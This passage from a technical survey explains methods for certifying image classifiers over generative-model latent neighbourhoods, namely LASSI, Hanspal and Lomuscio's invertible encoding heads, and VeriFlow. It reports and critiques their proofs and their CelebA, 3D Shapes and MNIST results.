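Only step 2 uses bijectivity, and step 3 depends on it. Wong and Kolter's certificates lacked such a step because their system could not recover the original picture and the size of the change from an altered picture. LASSI doesn't need to recover them separately, because two changes along the direction a add up in latent space and Glow's encoder returns exactly their sum.

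Kumar and Goldstein state the center smoothing guarantee for all neighbours at once, but their proof supports the stated confidence only for a single neighbour fixed in advance. A deployed system draws fresh random samples for each neighbour, and the proof relies on a property that each batch has only with high probability. Someone who could submit altered photographs repeatedly might eventually get a batch that lacks this property. The vote on the neighbour's label is also random, which adds a small chance of error that the 98.9% does not include.

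### Replacing Glow with a VAE

If LASSI used a VAE instead of Glow, with the mean of the encoder's distribution as the code, it could still calculate both radii, and the test could still succeed. The certificate would still cover the original photograph, because the photograph's code would still be the centre of the segment.

Step 2 would fail, because a decoded neighbour D(z′) might have a code other than z′. This happens with real VAEs. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) shows that an ordinarily trained VAE does not necessarily encode typical pictures from its own decoder consistently. The paper proposes additional training to bring the two codes closer together, but LASSI's proof requires them to be equal.

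Even a tiny error can move a code off the segment, because the segment has no width. Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, the vector a points along the first, and the photograph has the code (0, 0). The certificate covers the codes (t, 0) with |t| ≤ 1. If the picture decoded from (0.6, 0) has the code (0.58, 0.01), that code is just outside the segment. Center smoothing bounds how R changes along the first coordinate, but R could change sharply along the second. Even with Glow, rounding a decoded picture to whole brightness levels can push its code off the segment.

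With a VAE, the certificate would be of little use for fairness because it would cover x but not its neighbours. Covering x alone shows only that M(x) equals M(x), which is true of every model that gives repeatable answers. The certificate is informative only when it compares x with its neighbours.

### Results on CelebA

The main tests covered smile and earring recognition on 312 photographs, one in every 64 from the CelebA test set. The table gives the share of photographs certified for the smile task, averaged over five training runs. All columns except the last are for 64 by 64 pixel images.

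| Attribute that may change | Ordinary training | Extra training codes | LASSI | LASSI at 128 by 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% | 70.6% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Heavy make-up | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| Pale skin and youth | 0.4% | 9.9% | 97.3% | 69.4% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% | 72.7% |

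LASSI's additional certificates came with almost no loss of accuracy. With pale skin as the attribute, LASSI was 85.9% accurate on 64 by 64 pictures, against 86.3% for ordinary training. But since 98.0% of photographs had a certificate and the model misclassified 14.1%, at least 12.1% were both certified and misclassified. For those photographs, LASSI proves that the model makes the same mistake at every skin tone on the segment.

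The earrings task gave similar results, with certificates for 96.2% to 98.7% of photographs. The accuracy of 82.3% to 85.0% is less impressive, because always giving the more common answer would be right 78.2% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for heavy make-up, which is strongly correlated with earrings in CelebA. Peychev and colleagues gave the adversarial loss five times its usual weight for this pair.

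The model's provable consistency rose from 0.6% to 98.0%, but its actual consistency improved less. Peychev and colleagues also checked whether each photograph had the same label as the two endpoints of its segment. For pale skin, 78.4% of photographs did with ordinary training, 90.1% with extra training codes and 99.6% with LASSI. The model with ordinary training might therefore be consistent on anywhere from 0.6% to 78.4% of photographs. LASSI's model is consistent on at least 98.0%, apart from the small error probability, and at most 99.6%.

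Much of LASSI's advantage comes from smaller values of d_cs. With 100,000 votes and an error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote gives a d_rs of at most about 3.8 times the noise. When this noise was 0.25, LASSI still certified 97.1% of validation photographs for pale skin, so d_cs must have been below about 0.95 for every certified photograph. The average d_cs with ordinary training was 33.4. A network could reduce these distances by shrinking all of its outputs, but the noise added before the classifier would then hide the difference between a smile and a straight face. LASSI classified 89.7% of validation photographs correctly with a noise of 2.5, so its representations must still separate the two classes well.

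LASSI's improvement over ordinary training also depends on the direction a. When a was perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary, with a limit of 10 units either way, the segment for pale skin was nearly as long as before, yet ordinary training now gave certificates for 34.0% of photographs and LASSI for 98.8%. With a third type of direction, which accounts for correlations with the smile label, the figures were 89.0% and 98.6%. LASSI does well with all three directions, but the ordinarily trained model scores very low with one definition of "paler skin" and fairly high with another. An auditor therefore has to justify the choice of direction before drawing conclusions from a low score.

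Peychev and colleagues also tested whether R could be used for tasks its designers had not planned for. They trained R without a classification loss, then trained a linear classifier to recognise smiles from its output. For pale skin, 93.1% of photographs received a certificate, and accuracy was 86.2%. One organisation could therefore train R and let others build classifiers on it, although each new classifier needs its own randomized smoothing and comparison of radii.

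They also applied LASSI to FairFace, a second dataset of face photographs. The model estimates a person's age while the code moves along a direction for race. They halved ε to 0.5, so a FairFace certificate covers shifts of only up to half the difference between the group means in either direction.

### Larger pictures

Glow's latent space has 49,152 dimensions for images of 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 12,288 for images of 64 by 64. At the larger size, LASSI's accuracy on the smile task rose to about 90%, but the share of certified photographs fell for every attribute in the table. For pale skin it fell to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points across training runs, compared with 0.5 at the smaller size.

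This is still far better than the two alternatives, which certified no photographs for pale skin at this size. Peychev and colleagues kept all the settings they had chosen for smaller pictures, so tuning them again might recover part of the loss. On the earrings task, the certified shares fell less, to between 89.7% and 98.3%. However, many classifiers use pictures of 224 by 224 pixels or more, and two sizes are too few to tell how the results would change for larger pictures.

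### Certified photographs that failed a check

The endpoint check can also reveal false certificates. Peychev and colleagues ran it for all 150 combinations of three training methods, ten task-attribute pairs, and five training runs. In 8 combinations, one certified photograph had a different label from at least one of its endpoints, and the other 142 had no such case.

One mismatch in 312 photographs is 0.32%, within the permitted error of 1.1%. A serious mistake in the theory or the code would probably have produced many more mismatches, but the check covers only two points on each segment.

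### Which classifier gets the certificate

LASSI certifies only the complete model, which is Glow followed by two smoothed stages. It does not certify an ordinary classifier that takes pixels as input, even one trained on the same photographs for the same task.

For comparison, Peychev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the original 64 by 64 photographs and gave it nine evenly spaced pictures from each photograph's similarity set for pale skin. Its smile label stayed the same for only 75.2% of test photographs, so no verifier could certify it on a larger share. Some of the label changes may be correct, if the direction for pale skin also alters the smile.

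Replacing the ResNet-18 with LASSI lowers accuracy, and most of the drop comes from using Glow codes. On the smile task, the ResNet-18 classified 90.9% of test photographs correctly, an ordinary classifier on Glow codes 87.2%, and LASSI 85.9%. The 5-point difference between the ResNet-18 and LASSI is about 16 of the 312 photographs. Glow's code loses no information, but a smile may be harder for a network to detect there than in pixels arranged on a grid.

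The effect of using Glow codes on accuracy varies by task. Peychev and colleagues compared the same two ordinary classifiers on six other attributes. The classifier on Glow codes was 3.3 points less accurate than the ResNet-18 for an open mouth, about as accurate for lipstick, and 5.4 points more accurate for wavy hair, although the ResNet-18's wavy-hair score varied considerably between runs.

### A test against known originals

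All these results assume that Glow's similarity set contains the changes that matter. For faces, nobody can check this directly, because CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones. Peychev and colleagues therefore used 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room. Six independent factors determine each picture: the object's shape, size, colour and orientation, and the colours of the wall and floor. For any picture, the collection contains the same scene at all 15 orientations.

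The model had to predict which of ten colours the object had, whatever its orientation. To make this difficult, the researchers removed training pictures so that the first five colours appeared only at orientations 1 to 7 and the other five only at orientations 9 to 15. A model could then use orientation as a clue to colour, but this would fail on the test pictures, where all combinations occur.

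LASSI encoded the pictures with Glow, paired each low orientation with each high one, and took the difference between their mean codes, which gave 7 × 7 = 49 directions. The similarity set allows movement along all of them at once. Because this set is much larger than a line segment, LASSI sampled 100 codes per training picture instead of 10. The table gives the results on 300 test pictures.

| Measure | Ordinary training | LASSI |
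|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.0% | 100% |
| Pictures with a certificate | 0% | 81.3% |
| Pictures whose label differs between the 15 true orientations | 69.3% | 0.3% |

LASSI stopped the model from relying on orientation. This raised accuracy from 32.0% to 100%, because orientation was misleading in the test.

To test whether the certificates hold for true rotations, the researchers examined the scenes whose label differed between orientations. None of the 15 versions of those scenes had a certificate, so no certificate was wrong about the true pictures. They conclude that the certificates transfer to real changes.

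The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. LASSI's model failed on only one of the 300 pictures (0.3%), so a certificate could only have been wrong about that one. The model with ordinary training failed on 69.3% of the pictures, but it had no certificates to test. A model that fails often and still obtains many certificates would be a stronger test. The scenes are also far simpler than faces, with one object, plain surfaces and no factors beyond the six.

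### What LASSI leaves to the generative model

Peychev and colleagues call the quality of the generative model a significant bottleneck. Glow may absorb biases from its training images, and people's ideas about what makes two people similar can bias the choice of attribute. For this reason, they avoided gender and judgements such as "attractive". They also recommend that auditors look at decoded images from the similarity sets as well as the percentages.

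Looking at pictures can reveal a direction that changes the wrong attribute, but it is less useful for finding similar faces that lie outside the segment. For example, two photographs of the same person in different light will almost never have codes that differ by an exact multiple of the vector a, so a certificate for one does not extend to the other.

A certificate for each person also does not limit differences in error rates between groups. A model could give a constant answer along each face's own segment and still miss more smiles among dark-skinned people than among others, because one person's segment does not contain photographs of other people. An auditor concerned about such differences has to measure each group's error rates separately.

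## An invertible encoding head inside the classifier: Hanspal and Lomuscio

LASSI certifies only classifiers that run on Glow's codes. Hanspal and Lomuscio (CVPR 2023) certify an ordinary image classifier by using its first layers as most of the encoder. Only a short final piece of the encoder, the encoding head, has to be invertible. The certificate then covers the real photograph exactly, even if the image decoder is poor, and most proofs take a few seconds or less. However, the verifier analyses only the last layers of the classifier, and the latent set may leave out the images the user cares about.

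### How the certificate reaches the real image

The method cuts the classifier N in two. The feature network F contains the first layers and turns a picture x into a list of numbers, its features. The task head T turns the features into a label, so N(x) = T(F(x)). Hanspal and Lomuscio attach the encoding head H after F. It maps the features to a latent code with the same number of entries, so the full encoder is

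E(x) = H(F(x)).

A deep decoder D turns codes back into pictures. H is invertible, but F usually is not, because F compresses thousands of pixel values into a few dozen or a few hundred features.

To certify x, the user chooses a latent neighbourhood Z around E(x), and the verifier tries to prove that

T(H⁻¹(z)) = c for every z in Z.

The proof applies to the photograph for a simple reason:

1. The photograph's code, z = H(F(x)), lies in Z.
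2. Inverting the head gives H⁻¹(z) = F(x), which are the features that the classifier calculates from the real photograph.
3. The task head turns these features into T(F(x)) = N(x), so N(x) = c.

These steps do not use the decoder, so its reconstruction error does not affect them. They also apply to any other picture whose code lies in Z. The certificate applies after the encoder, because N gives the same answer as E followed by H⁻¹ and T.

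In a small example, a photograph has the features (3, 1), and the head adds the second feature to the first, which gives the latent code (4, 1). T returns class 1 when the first feature is larger than the second. If the first latent coordinate varies from 3 to 5 while the second stays at 1, inverting the head gives features from (2, 1) to (4, 1). T returns class 1 for all of them, so the photograph is certified.

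The certificate may not cover decoded pictures, because their codes can fall outside the segment. The same problem would arise if LASSI used a VAE. GenProve's certificates cover the decoded pictures but may not cover the photograph.

F may also give several pictures the same features. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that this does not invalidate their proof, because N must give all of these pictures the same label. That label can still be wrong, since if F gives a stop sign and a speed limit sign identical features, N will misclassify at least one of them.

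### Two kinds of invertible head

The first kind of head consists of fully connected layers, each paired with an invertible activation function. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. Most verifiers support these layers, and they are easier to train than the alternative, but training can produce a matrix that is almost impossible to invert accurately. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore check the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. If the smallest is 0.001, the inverse can magnify a rounding error a thousandfold.

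The second kind uses coupling layers like Glow's, which are invertible by construction. Standard verifiers do not support the original version, which multiplies one half of the input by a scale calculated from the other half. Hanspal and Lomuscio simplify it to

y_a = s·x_a + W·x_b + b,  y_b = x_b,

where s, W and b stay fixed after training. This is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so a verifier can handle it, but the layer can no longer bend the space. They found this version harder to train. A head with a single layer was enough for good reconstructions.

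The code must have as many entries as there are features, so where the classifier is cut determines the size of the latent space. An earlier cut usually gives a longer code and leaves more layers for the verifier. The published codes have between 32 and 1,024 entries, far fewer than Glow's.

In principle, the generative model around the head can be a VAE, a GAN or a flow. A flow works only if F outputs as many values as it takes in, which is rare in a classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio used VAEs, whose training keeps most codes within a limited range. Because a VAE draws its codes at random, a step that has no inverse, they define Z over the means and spreads that the encoder outputs.

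### Segments, axes and regions

Each of their three types of latent neighbourhood represents a different question about the classifier.

- **Segment.** The user supplies two photographs, such as a face and its mirror image, and Z is the path between their codes.
- **Axis.** Z is an interval of up to ε on either side of the photograph's value in one or more latent dimensions that training has tied to an attribute or a pose.
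- **Region.** Z is a box that allows every latent dimension to change by up to ε at once.

The published formula for the segment uses a separate interpolation factor for each latent dimension. Read literally, this describes a box with the two codes at opposite corners, a much larger set than a path. The text and figures consistently describe a path, so the formula is probably loose notation.

Axis queries need special training, in which one latent dimension learns to represent an attribute such as glasses, from 0 (no glasses) to 1 (glasses). The whole code has to come from the features for the head to be invertible, so the head can't append the attribute's label to the code the way many conditional generators do.

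### The CelebA comparison

For their main comparison, Hanspal and Lomuscio used a small convolutional network that classifies the gender of 64 by 64 CelebA faces with 92% accuracy. They ran 100 segment queries, each between a face and its flipped version, through the three decoders mentioned earlier and then with four encoding heads, which cut the classifier at different points. All pipelines used VeriNet as the verifier, and the queries apparently included only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

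| Pipeline | Activations to analyse | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Average seconds per safe proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18-sized decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Head, 64 dimensions | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head, 192 dimensions | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 |
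| Head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

With the ResNet-18-sized decoder, the undecided queries reached the 800-second time limit. With the 32-dimensional head, every query was decided, and proofs of safety took 0.4 seconds on average. However, its decoder was slightly less accurate than the ResNet-18-sized one.

The pipelines do differ in speed, but their numbers of safe queries are not comparable because they define different latent sets. All of them tested the same classifier on the same pairs of photographs. With the largest decoder, the verifier found a misclassified decoded picture for 42 pairs, while the 32-dimensional head failed on only one. At least 41 pairs are therefore unsafe by one definition and safe by the other. Attacks on the latent sets also succeeded more often through a decoder, where the classifier kept an accuracy of 64% to 69%, than through a head, where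 it kept 87% to 91%.

Some of the failures with a decoder may come from blurred or distorted pictures that no camera would produce. The high success rate with a head may be less impressive than it looks, because linearity could also explain it. If the head only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, as the simplified coupling layers do, a latent segment corresponds to a straight line between the features of the two photographs. If the task head is also a single linear layer that picks the class with the highest score, one class's lead over another changes at a constant rate along that line, so a lead that is positive at both ends is positive everywhere in between.

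In that case, a proof adds nothing to running the classifier on the two photographs. The 32-dimensional pipeline is a little more complex because the verifier has to analyse one layer of 64 activations, but it is close enough to the linear case that 99 safe segments are weak evidence that the classifier can handle changes in head pose.

The computational advantage also holds for larger networks and pictures. On 128 by 128 pictures of faces, with a classifier of 72,000 ReLUs, a 64-dimensional head gave 95 proofs of safety, averaging 0.4 seconds each, while the ResNet-18-sized decoder again gave none. For ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers, the heads gave between 92 and 96 proofs of safety out of 100, in 1.9 to 4.7 seconds each. Proof time depends mainly on the layers after the cut, so a larger picture or a deeper feature network adds little to it.

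The decoder of the 64-dimensional head for the larger faces has a root-mean-square error of 0.23 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 29 brightness levels out of 255. The 95 proofs are still valid, but an auditor who looked at the decoded pictures would have a poor idea of what the proofs cover.

### Axis and region queries

When training had tied a dimension to a particular change, Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify axis queries over almost the dimension's entire range for many pictures of clothing and traffic signs. Other dimensions were safe only for much smaller changes. This may be because moving along some of them turns the object into a different one, as the decoded pictures show. The classifier ought to change its label there, so a failed proof does not always mean the classifier is at fault.

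Larger latent spaces made this training harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio used a separate detector to check whether pictures decoded along an axis showed the intended change, and it found that change less often when the latent space was larger. A proof along an axis meant to represent rotation is of little use for certifying rotation if moving along that axis does not rotate the picture as intended.

Region queries mostly failed. With 32-dimensional heads, the largest ε for which any query succeeded was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of queries succeeded at that ε. Hanspal and Lomuscio illustrate regions with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, where the decoded pictures vary visibly. Even the smaller of these regions is 10 times as wide in each of the 32 dimensions as one with ε = 0.01.

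This failure matters more than the success with segments suggests, because regions are the queries most likely to cover real photographs that nobody has encoded yet. Like a latent ball in a flow, a certified box covers a small pixel ball around the photograph and any other real photograph whose code falls inside the box, while a segment covers almost no photographs beyond the two at its ends.

### Counterexamples and the decoder

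When a query is unsafe, the verifier returns a code z* in Z for which T(H⁻¹(z*)) is the wrong label. A user will want to see a picture that the classifier gets wrong, which requires decoding z*, so the decoder's quality matters again. Hanspal and Lomuscio run the full classifier on the decoded picture and count the counterexample as valid only if the picture also gets the wrong label.

In the earlier example, a wider segment might contain the code (1.9, 1), which corresponds to the features (0.9, 1) and therefore to class 0. But if the decoder turns this code into a picture with the features (1.05, 1), the classifier returns class 1, so the user has no picture that shows the failure.

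This was common for faces. The table shows how many counterexamples were valid at first and how many were valid after a gradient search from z*. The last two columns give the median number of search steps from z* and from an ordinary starting point.

| Dataset | Valid at first | Valid after the search | Steps from z* | Steps from an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34% | 100% | 2.75 | 174 |
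| Traffic signs | 85% | 92% | 11 | 385 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 70% | 96% | 9.6 | 150 |

The short searches show that z* is usually close to a real failure, so the verifier is useful for finding one. The CelebA percentages probably rest on few cases, since the main comparison found only 28 unsafe queries across its four heads.

A counterexample can be invalid because the decoder turned z* into a picture with the wrong features, or because no picture has the features H⁻¹(z*). We can't tell which from the decoded picture alone. An "unsafe" result is therefore a reason to investigate, and it proves a fault in the classifier only once someone finds a misclassified picture. A "safe" result needs no such check for pictures whose codes lie in Z.

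### The classifier helps to define its own test

Hanspal and Lomuscio raise the objection to their own method that the network under test partly determines the specification it must meet. The feature network F is part of the classifier and also determines which pictures have codes in Z.

They reply that F and H together can be seen as an independent encoder. In a pipeline like GenProve's, the decoder produces a picture from a code, and the classifier's first layers extract the picture's features. H⁻¹ maps the code directly to the features, so they describe it as an equivalent of those two steps that needs less computation. From this perspective, they argue, their approach is identical to the traditional one.

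The reply is correct about the form of the calculation, but the shortcut removes a test of F. Suppose F works well on front and side views of faces, but maps a face turned by 45 degrees to features that lead to the wrong label. A pipeline with a decoder generates a face at roughly 45 degrees and runs F on it, so the verifier may find the error. With an encoding head, the verifier moves along a straight or slightly curved line from the front view's features to the side view's. F never runs on an intermediate face, so the query can be safe even though the classifier fails on the real one.

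An independent encoder can also miss the turned face, because the face's code may lie off the segment, but the decoder would still supply some substitute for it. With the 32-dimensional head, nearly all of the classifier's roughly 6,000 ReLUs are in F, and the proof tests them only on the two photographs. In the comparison between pipelines, the same classifier failed far more often on decoded pictures, which fits this explanation, although poor decoders could produce the same pattern.

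An earlier experiment shows another way late features can limit a specification. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that calculates from camera images where a car should drive next. They trained a small extra network to detect properties of the scene, such as a bend to the right, from the features in the Audi network's last layers. A verifier then checked whether any features that the extra network classified as a right bend could still lead to a dangerous output.

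The method proved, under assumptions about the range of features, that the network's suggested steering would never be far to the left in a right bend. But when Cheng and colleagues tried to detect traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the extra network did little better than chance. They suggest that the Audi network had discarded this information because its output did not depend on that traffic. No encoding head could recover such a property from the same features, because an invertible layer cannot add information.

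Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge this limit. If the last layers have lost too much information, they move the head to an earlier layer, which they say takes little computation because the original classifier can stay frozen. This partly answers the objection about self-definition, since the proof then covers more of the classifier, but it also makes the code longer and adds layers to analyse. They also say that some classifiers may need to be trained together with the generative model, in which case the certificate would apply to the retrained classifier instead of the original.

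The specification can also come from a different model. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A user can require, for example, that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the picture than "ears". CLIP's text encoder supplies a direction for each concept, so the meaning of "wheels" doesn't depend on the classifier.

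Mangal and colleagues avoid analysing CLIP's large image encoder by learning a matrix and a constant that translate the classifier's features into CLIP's representation as closely as possible. The specification is therefore only partly independent of the classifier, because the concepts come from CLIP but their measured strength in a picture still depends on the classifier's features. The translation also adds an error.

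### Missing images and impossible features

Hanspal and Lomuscio list two ways an encoder can misrepresent a change, and say that their method solves neither. A picture with the intended change may have a code outside Z, and Z may contain codes that do not correspond to that change.

Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far the codes of an object's intermediate poses lay from the line segment between the codes of its two most extreme poses, using pictures for which they could generate the intermediate poses. They divided this distance by the square root of the number of latent dimensions to get a typical deviation per dimension. For most queries, the deviations were low compared with those of an untrained model. They fell further when training pushed the encoder and decoder closer to being inverses of each other, or when a second network guided the path between the codes, but the verification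 outcomes hardly changed.

A low deviation is still not enough for a proof. The smallest value marked on their published scale is 0.3, and a box would need an ε of at least 0.3 to reach a code that far from the segment. The largest ε at which any region query succeeded was 0.01. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data, but a thirtyfold gap would probably remain if the data were the same.

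The second problem can be worse here than in a flow. *VeriFlow* also reports that its latent sets probably include untypical inputs, but every code in a flow decodes to some picture with exactly that code. An encoding head is invertible only back to the features. If F ends in a ReLU, for instance, no picture can give a negative feature, yet H⁻¹ may map part of Z to negative features. A proof that covers these extra codes is still valid, but they can prevent a proof if the task head gives the wrong label for features that never occur.

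Cheng and colleagues dealt with impossible features by recording each feature's range over the training pictures and analysing only combinations within those ranges. These ranges were often too loose on their own, so the team sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring features. Since a new picture can fall outside the recorded limits, their proof holds only while a monitor checks every picture from the car's camera.

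A similar monitor would suit the encoding head. In SAIL Group's *SAIL (formerly VAS) Group has a paper on verification against LVM-based specifications* (2023), Hanspal names autonomous driving and flying as areas where this kind of verification matters, and both constantly produce new pictures. The classifier already calculates F(x) for each picture, so applying H and checking whether the code lies in a certified set would take very little extra time. If the code is in the set, the existing proof covers that exact picture, with no decoder and no assumption about how the picture arose. But a new picture's code will almost never lie exactly on a certified segment, and boxes with ε = 0.01 are probably too small to contain many new codes.

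## VeriFlow: a flow built for exact verifiers

LASSI and the encoding head both avoid analysing an image decoder, but neither certifies an entire ordinary pixel classifier. To certify one over a flow's latent neighbourhood, a verifier has to pass the neighbourhood through both the flow's decoder and the classifier, and exact verifiers cannot represent some of the operations in Glow's decoder. Faried Abu Zaid, Daniel Neider and Mustafa Yalçıner designed VeriFlow, a flow without these operations, to work with existing verifiers.

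*VeriFlow* first appeared in June 2024, and a revised version was published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Most of its experiments test how a digit classifier behaves on every likely picture of a digit. The paper does not include a certificate for the neighbourhood of one real picture, although computing one would require the same parts.

### Why Glow's scaling is hard to verify

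Glow's decoder inverts a coupling layer by calculating x_a = (y_a − t)/s, where s and t depend on y_b. Both y_a and y_b can vary over a latent neighbourhood, so the decoder multiplies two varying numbers, y_a − t and 1/s, and it needs an exponential to calculate 1/s. The graph of this product is curved, so no finite set of flat pieces matches it exactly. Replacing the exponential with a ReLU network would not remove this curvature, because the product would remain.

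Exact verifiers such as Marabou rely on linear arithmetic, in which a formula may add variables and multiply them by constants but may not multiply them by each other. A ReLU fits because it has two cases, both linear. Solvers for curved functions exist, but Abu Zaid and colleagues describe them as slower.

Bound propagation can enclose a product between planes. If the two factors range over intervals of widths a and b, even the tightest pair of lower planes falls up to ab/4 below the true product. Halving both intervals cuts this error to a quarter but replaces one case with four. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, which chooses such splits automatically and can verify networks with multiplications, including Vision Transformers. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition described in *The 7th International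 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

A verifier can therefore attempt a decoder like Glow's, but the decoder's size is a serious obstacle. Glow's model for 64 by 64 pictures contains about 553,000 of these products and 67 million ReLUs, and halving the ranges of just 20 factors gives about a million cases.

### A coupling layer that only shifts

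An additive coupling layer, the kind that NICE introduced, has no scale:

- Encoding: y_a = x_a + m(x_b), y_b = x_b
- Decoding: x_a = y_a − m(y_b), x_b = y_b

If m is a ReLU network, it is piecewise affine, and so are the sum and the difference. Encoding and decoding have matching pieces because both apply m to the unchanged half. A composition of piecewise affine functions is also piecewise affine. A decoder built from such layers and fixed matrices, followed by a ReLU classifier, is therefore one large network that an exact verifier can handle.

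For pictures with two pixels, let the first pixel shift the second by m(x₁) = 2·max(x₁ − 0.75, 0). The real image (1, 2) gets a shift of 0.5, so its code is (1, 2.5). If the first latent coordinate varies from 0.5 to 1.5 while the second stays at 2.5, the decoded pictures form two line segments, from (0.5, 2.5) to (0.75, 2.5) and from there to (1.5, 1). The real image lies on the second segment.

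Suppose a classifier returns class 1 whenever x₂ exceeds 0.5. A verifier only has to check the three points where the pieces start and end, because x₂ always reaches its lowest value on a straight piece at one of the ends. x₂ is above 0.5 at all three points, so the certificate holds. The scaling layer in the earlier two-pixel example produced a curve, and checking a few points on a curve does not prove that x₂ stays above 0.5 between them.

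This layer can compute its shift from x_b with any ReLU network, so it can transform the latent space nonlinearly, unlike the simplified coupling layers in Hanspal and Lomuscio's encoding head.

### VeriFlow's layers

VeriFlow's decoder D consists of blocks of the form

B = A⁻¹ ∘ C ∘ A.

The affine layer A multiplies its input by an invertible matrix and adds a constant, C is an additive coupling layer, and A⁻¹ undoes A. This lets the coupling layer shift mixtures of values instead of a fixed half of them. Abu Zaid and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that this works better than simply alternating affine and coupling layers. One more affine layer follows the last block.

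A general matrix for a 28×28 image would need 614,656 parameters. VeriFlow instead uses the same small matrix at every position, as Glow's 1×1 convolution does, and stores it as the product of a lower and an upper triangular matrix to keep it invertible.

A layer that only shifts leaves volumes unchanged, and A⁻¹ cancels any change A makes to them. The only net change comes from the final layer, which multiplies every volume by the same number. The determinant of D is therefore the same at every code, which matters for describing likely pictures.

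The blocks are unsuitable for interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation. Suppose A rotates two values by 45 degrees and the shift in C is zero, so the block returns its input unchanged. Interval arithmetic widens a box by a factor of √2 in A and again in A⁻¹, so the box comes out twice as wide. After ten such blocks it would be about 1,000 times as wide. Zonotopes and linear bounds follow affine steps exactly, so they avoid this widening.

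### Likely pictures as linear constraints

Where Glow assumes normally distributed codes, VeriFlow uses a distribution whose density depends only on the ℓ1 length of the code,

‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_d|.

The designer chooses a distribution ρ for this length and spreads the probability evenly over all codes of the same length. The density is

p(z) = ρ(r)/V′(r), with r = ‖z‖₁,

where V(r) is the volume of the set of codes with length at most r. The Laplace distribution is the best-known example.

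If the density falls as the length ‖z‖₁ grows, the most likely codes are those with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r for some limit r. A verifier can express this limit with linear constraints by adding a helper variable aᵢ for each coordinate and requiring aᵢ ≥ zᵢ, aᵢ ≥ −zᵢ and a₁ + … + a_d ≤ r. A 28 by 28 picture needs 1,569 of these inequalities. With a normal distribution, the limit would apply to a sum of squares, which is not linear.

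Likely codes decode to likely pictures only because D's determinant is constant. Suppose the codes are single numbers, with density 0.5 near 0 and 0.25 near 1. If the decoder stretches intervals near 0 by a factor of 4 and leaves those near 1 alone, the output densities are 0.125 and 0.25, so the less likely code has the more likely output. A decoder that stretches all intervals equally keeps the order. In VeriFlow, decoding the densest set of codes with total probability q therefore gives exactly the densest set of pictures with total probability q.

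To fix this density region, the user chooses a probability q and sets r so that the code's length is at most r with probability q. For a two-dimensional Laplace distribution, that probability is 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r), so r ≈ 1.68 gives a region with half the total probability.

The region is harder to interpret in higher dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the region with 1% of the Laplace probability has a radius of about 78, and the one with 99% has a radius of about 125. The smaller region has corners where one coordinate is 78 and the rest are 0, but the largest coordinate of a typical code is about 5. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to return such extreme points as counterexamples, and that these often decode to unrealistic pictures even in a region meant to hold the most typical 1%.

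Giving the length a log-normal distribution produced better pictures. The 1% region then has a radius of about 31% of the median length, instead of 78%. The VeriFlow paper still describes calibrating density regions as a challenge that needs more research.

### One proof for all likely pictures

VeriFlow's robustness question is global. For a classifier N and a pixel distance ε, it asks whether

N(x′) = N(D(z)) for every z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r and every x′ within ε of D(z).

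Unlike an ordinary, local proof, a global proof covers the pixel balls around infinitely many pictures, including every real picture x whose code lies in the region. To check whether x is covered, a user encodes it and adds up the absolute values of the code.

If the flow models the data well, a region with probability q contains a fraction q of real pictures. The robustness section of the AAAI paper gives this fraction as 1 − q, but the paper's definition of the region implies q, and the *VeriFlow* poster also gives q.

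A global proof exists only if the classifier gives every picture decoded from the latent region the same label. The region is a single connected set and D is continuous, so the set of decoded pictures is connected too. If the label never changes within ε of any of these pictures, it cannot change anywhere among them. With a flow trained on all ten digits, an accurate classifier would therefore fail if the region decoded to two different digits. The verification experiments use flows trained on one digit at a time, which avoids this problem but requires pictures sorted by class.

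### Experiments on handwritten digits

The 2024 experiments used MNIST digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Each flow had three coupling layers with 100 neurons, and the classifiers were about 90% accurate. The 2026 experiment used full-size, 28 by 28 pixel pictures of zeros, a flow with one coupling block, and a two-layer classifier with 91% accuracy.

| Year | Property | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
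| 2024 | Every picture in the 1% region that the classifier labels 7 (or 8) gets high confidence | Marabou 2 | False, with counterexamples that look like digits |
| 2024 | Every picture from part of the 1% region gets the label 0, for classifiers of 1 to 15 layers | Marabou 2 and ERAN | Proved within seconds, with ERAN up to 70 times faster |
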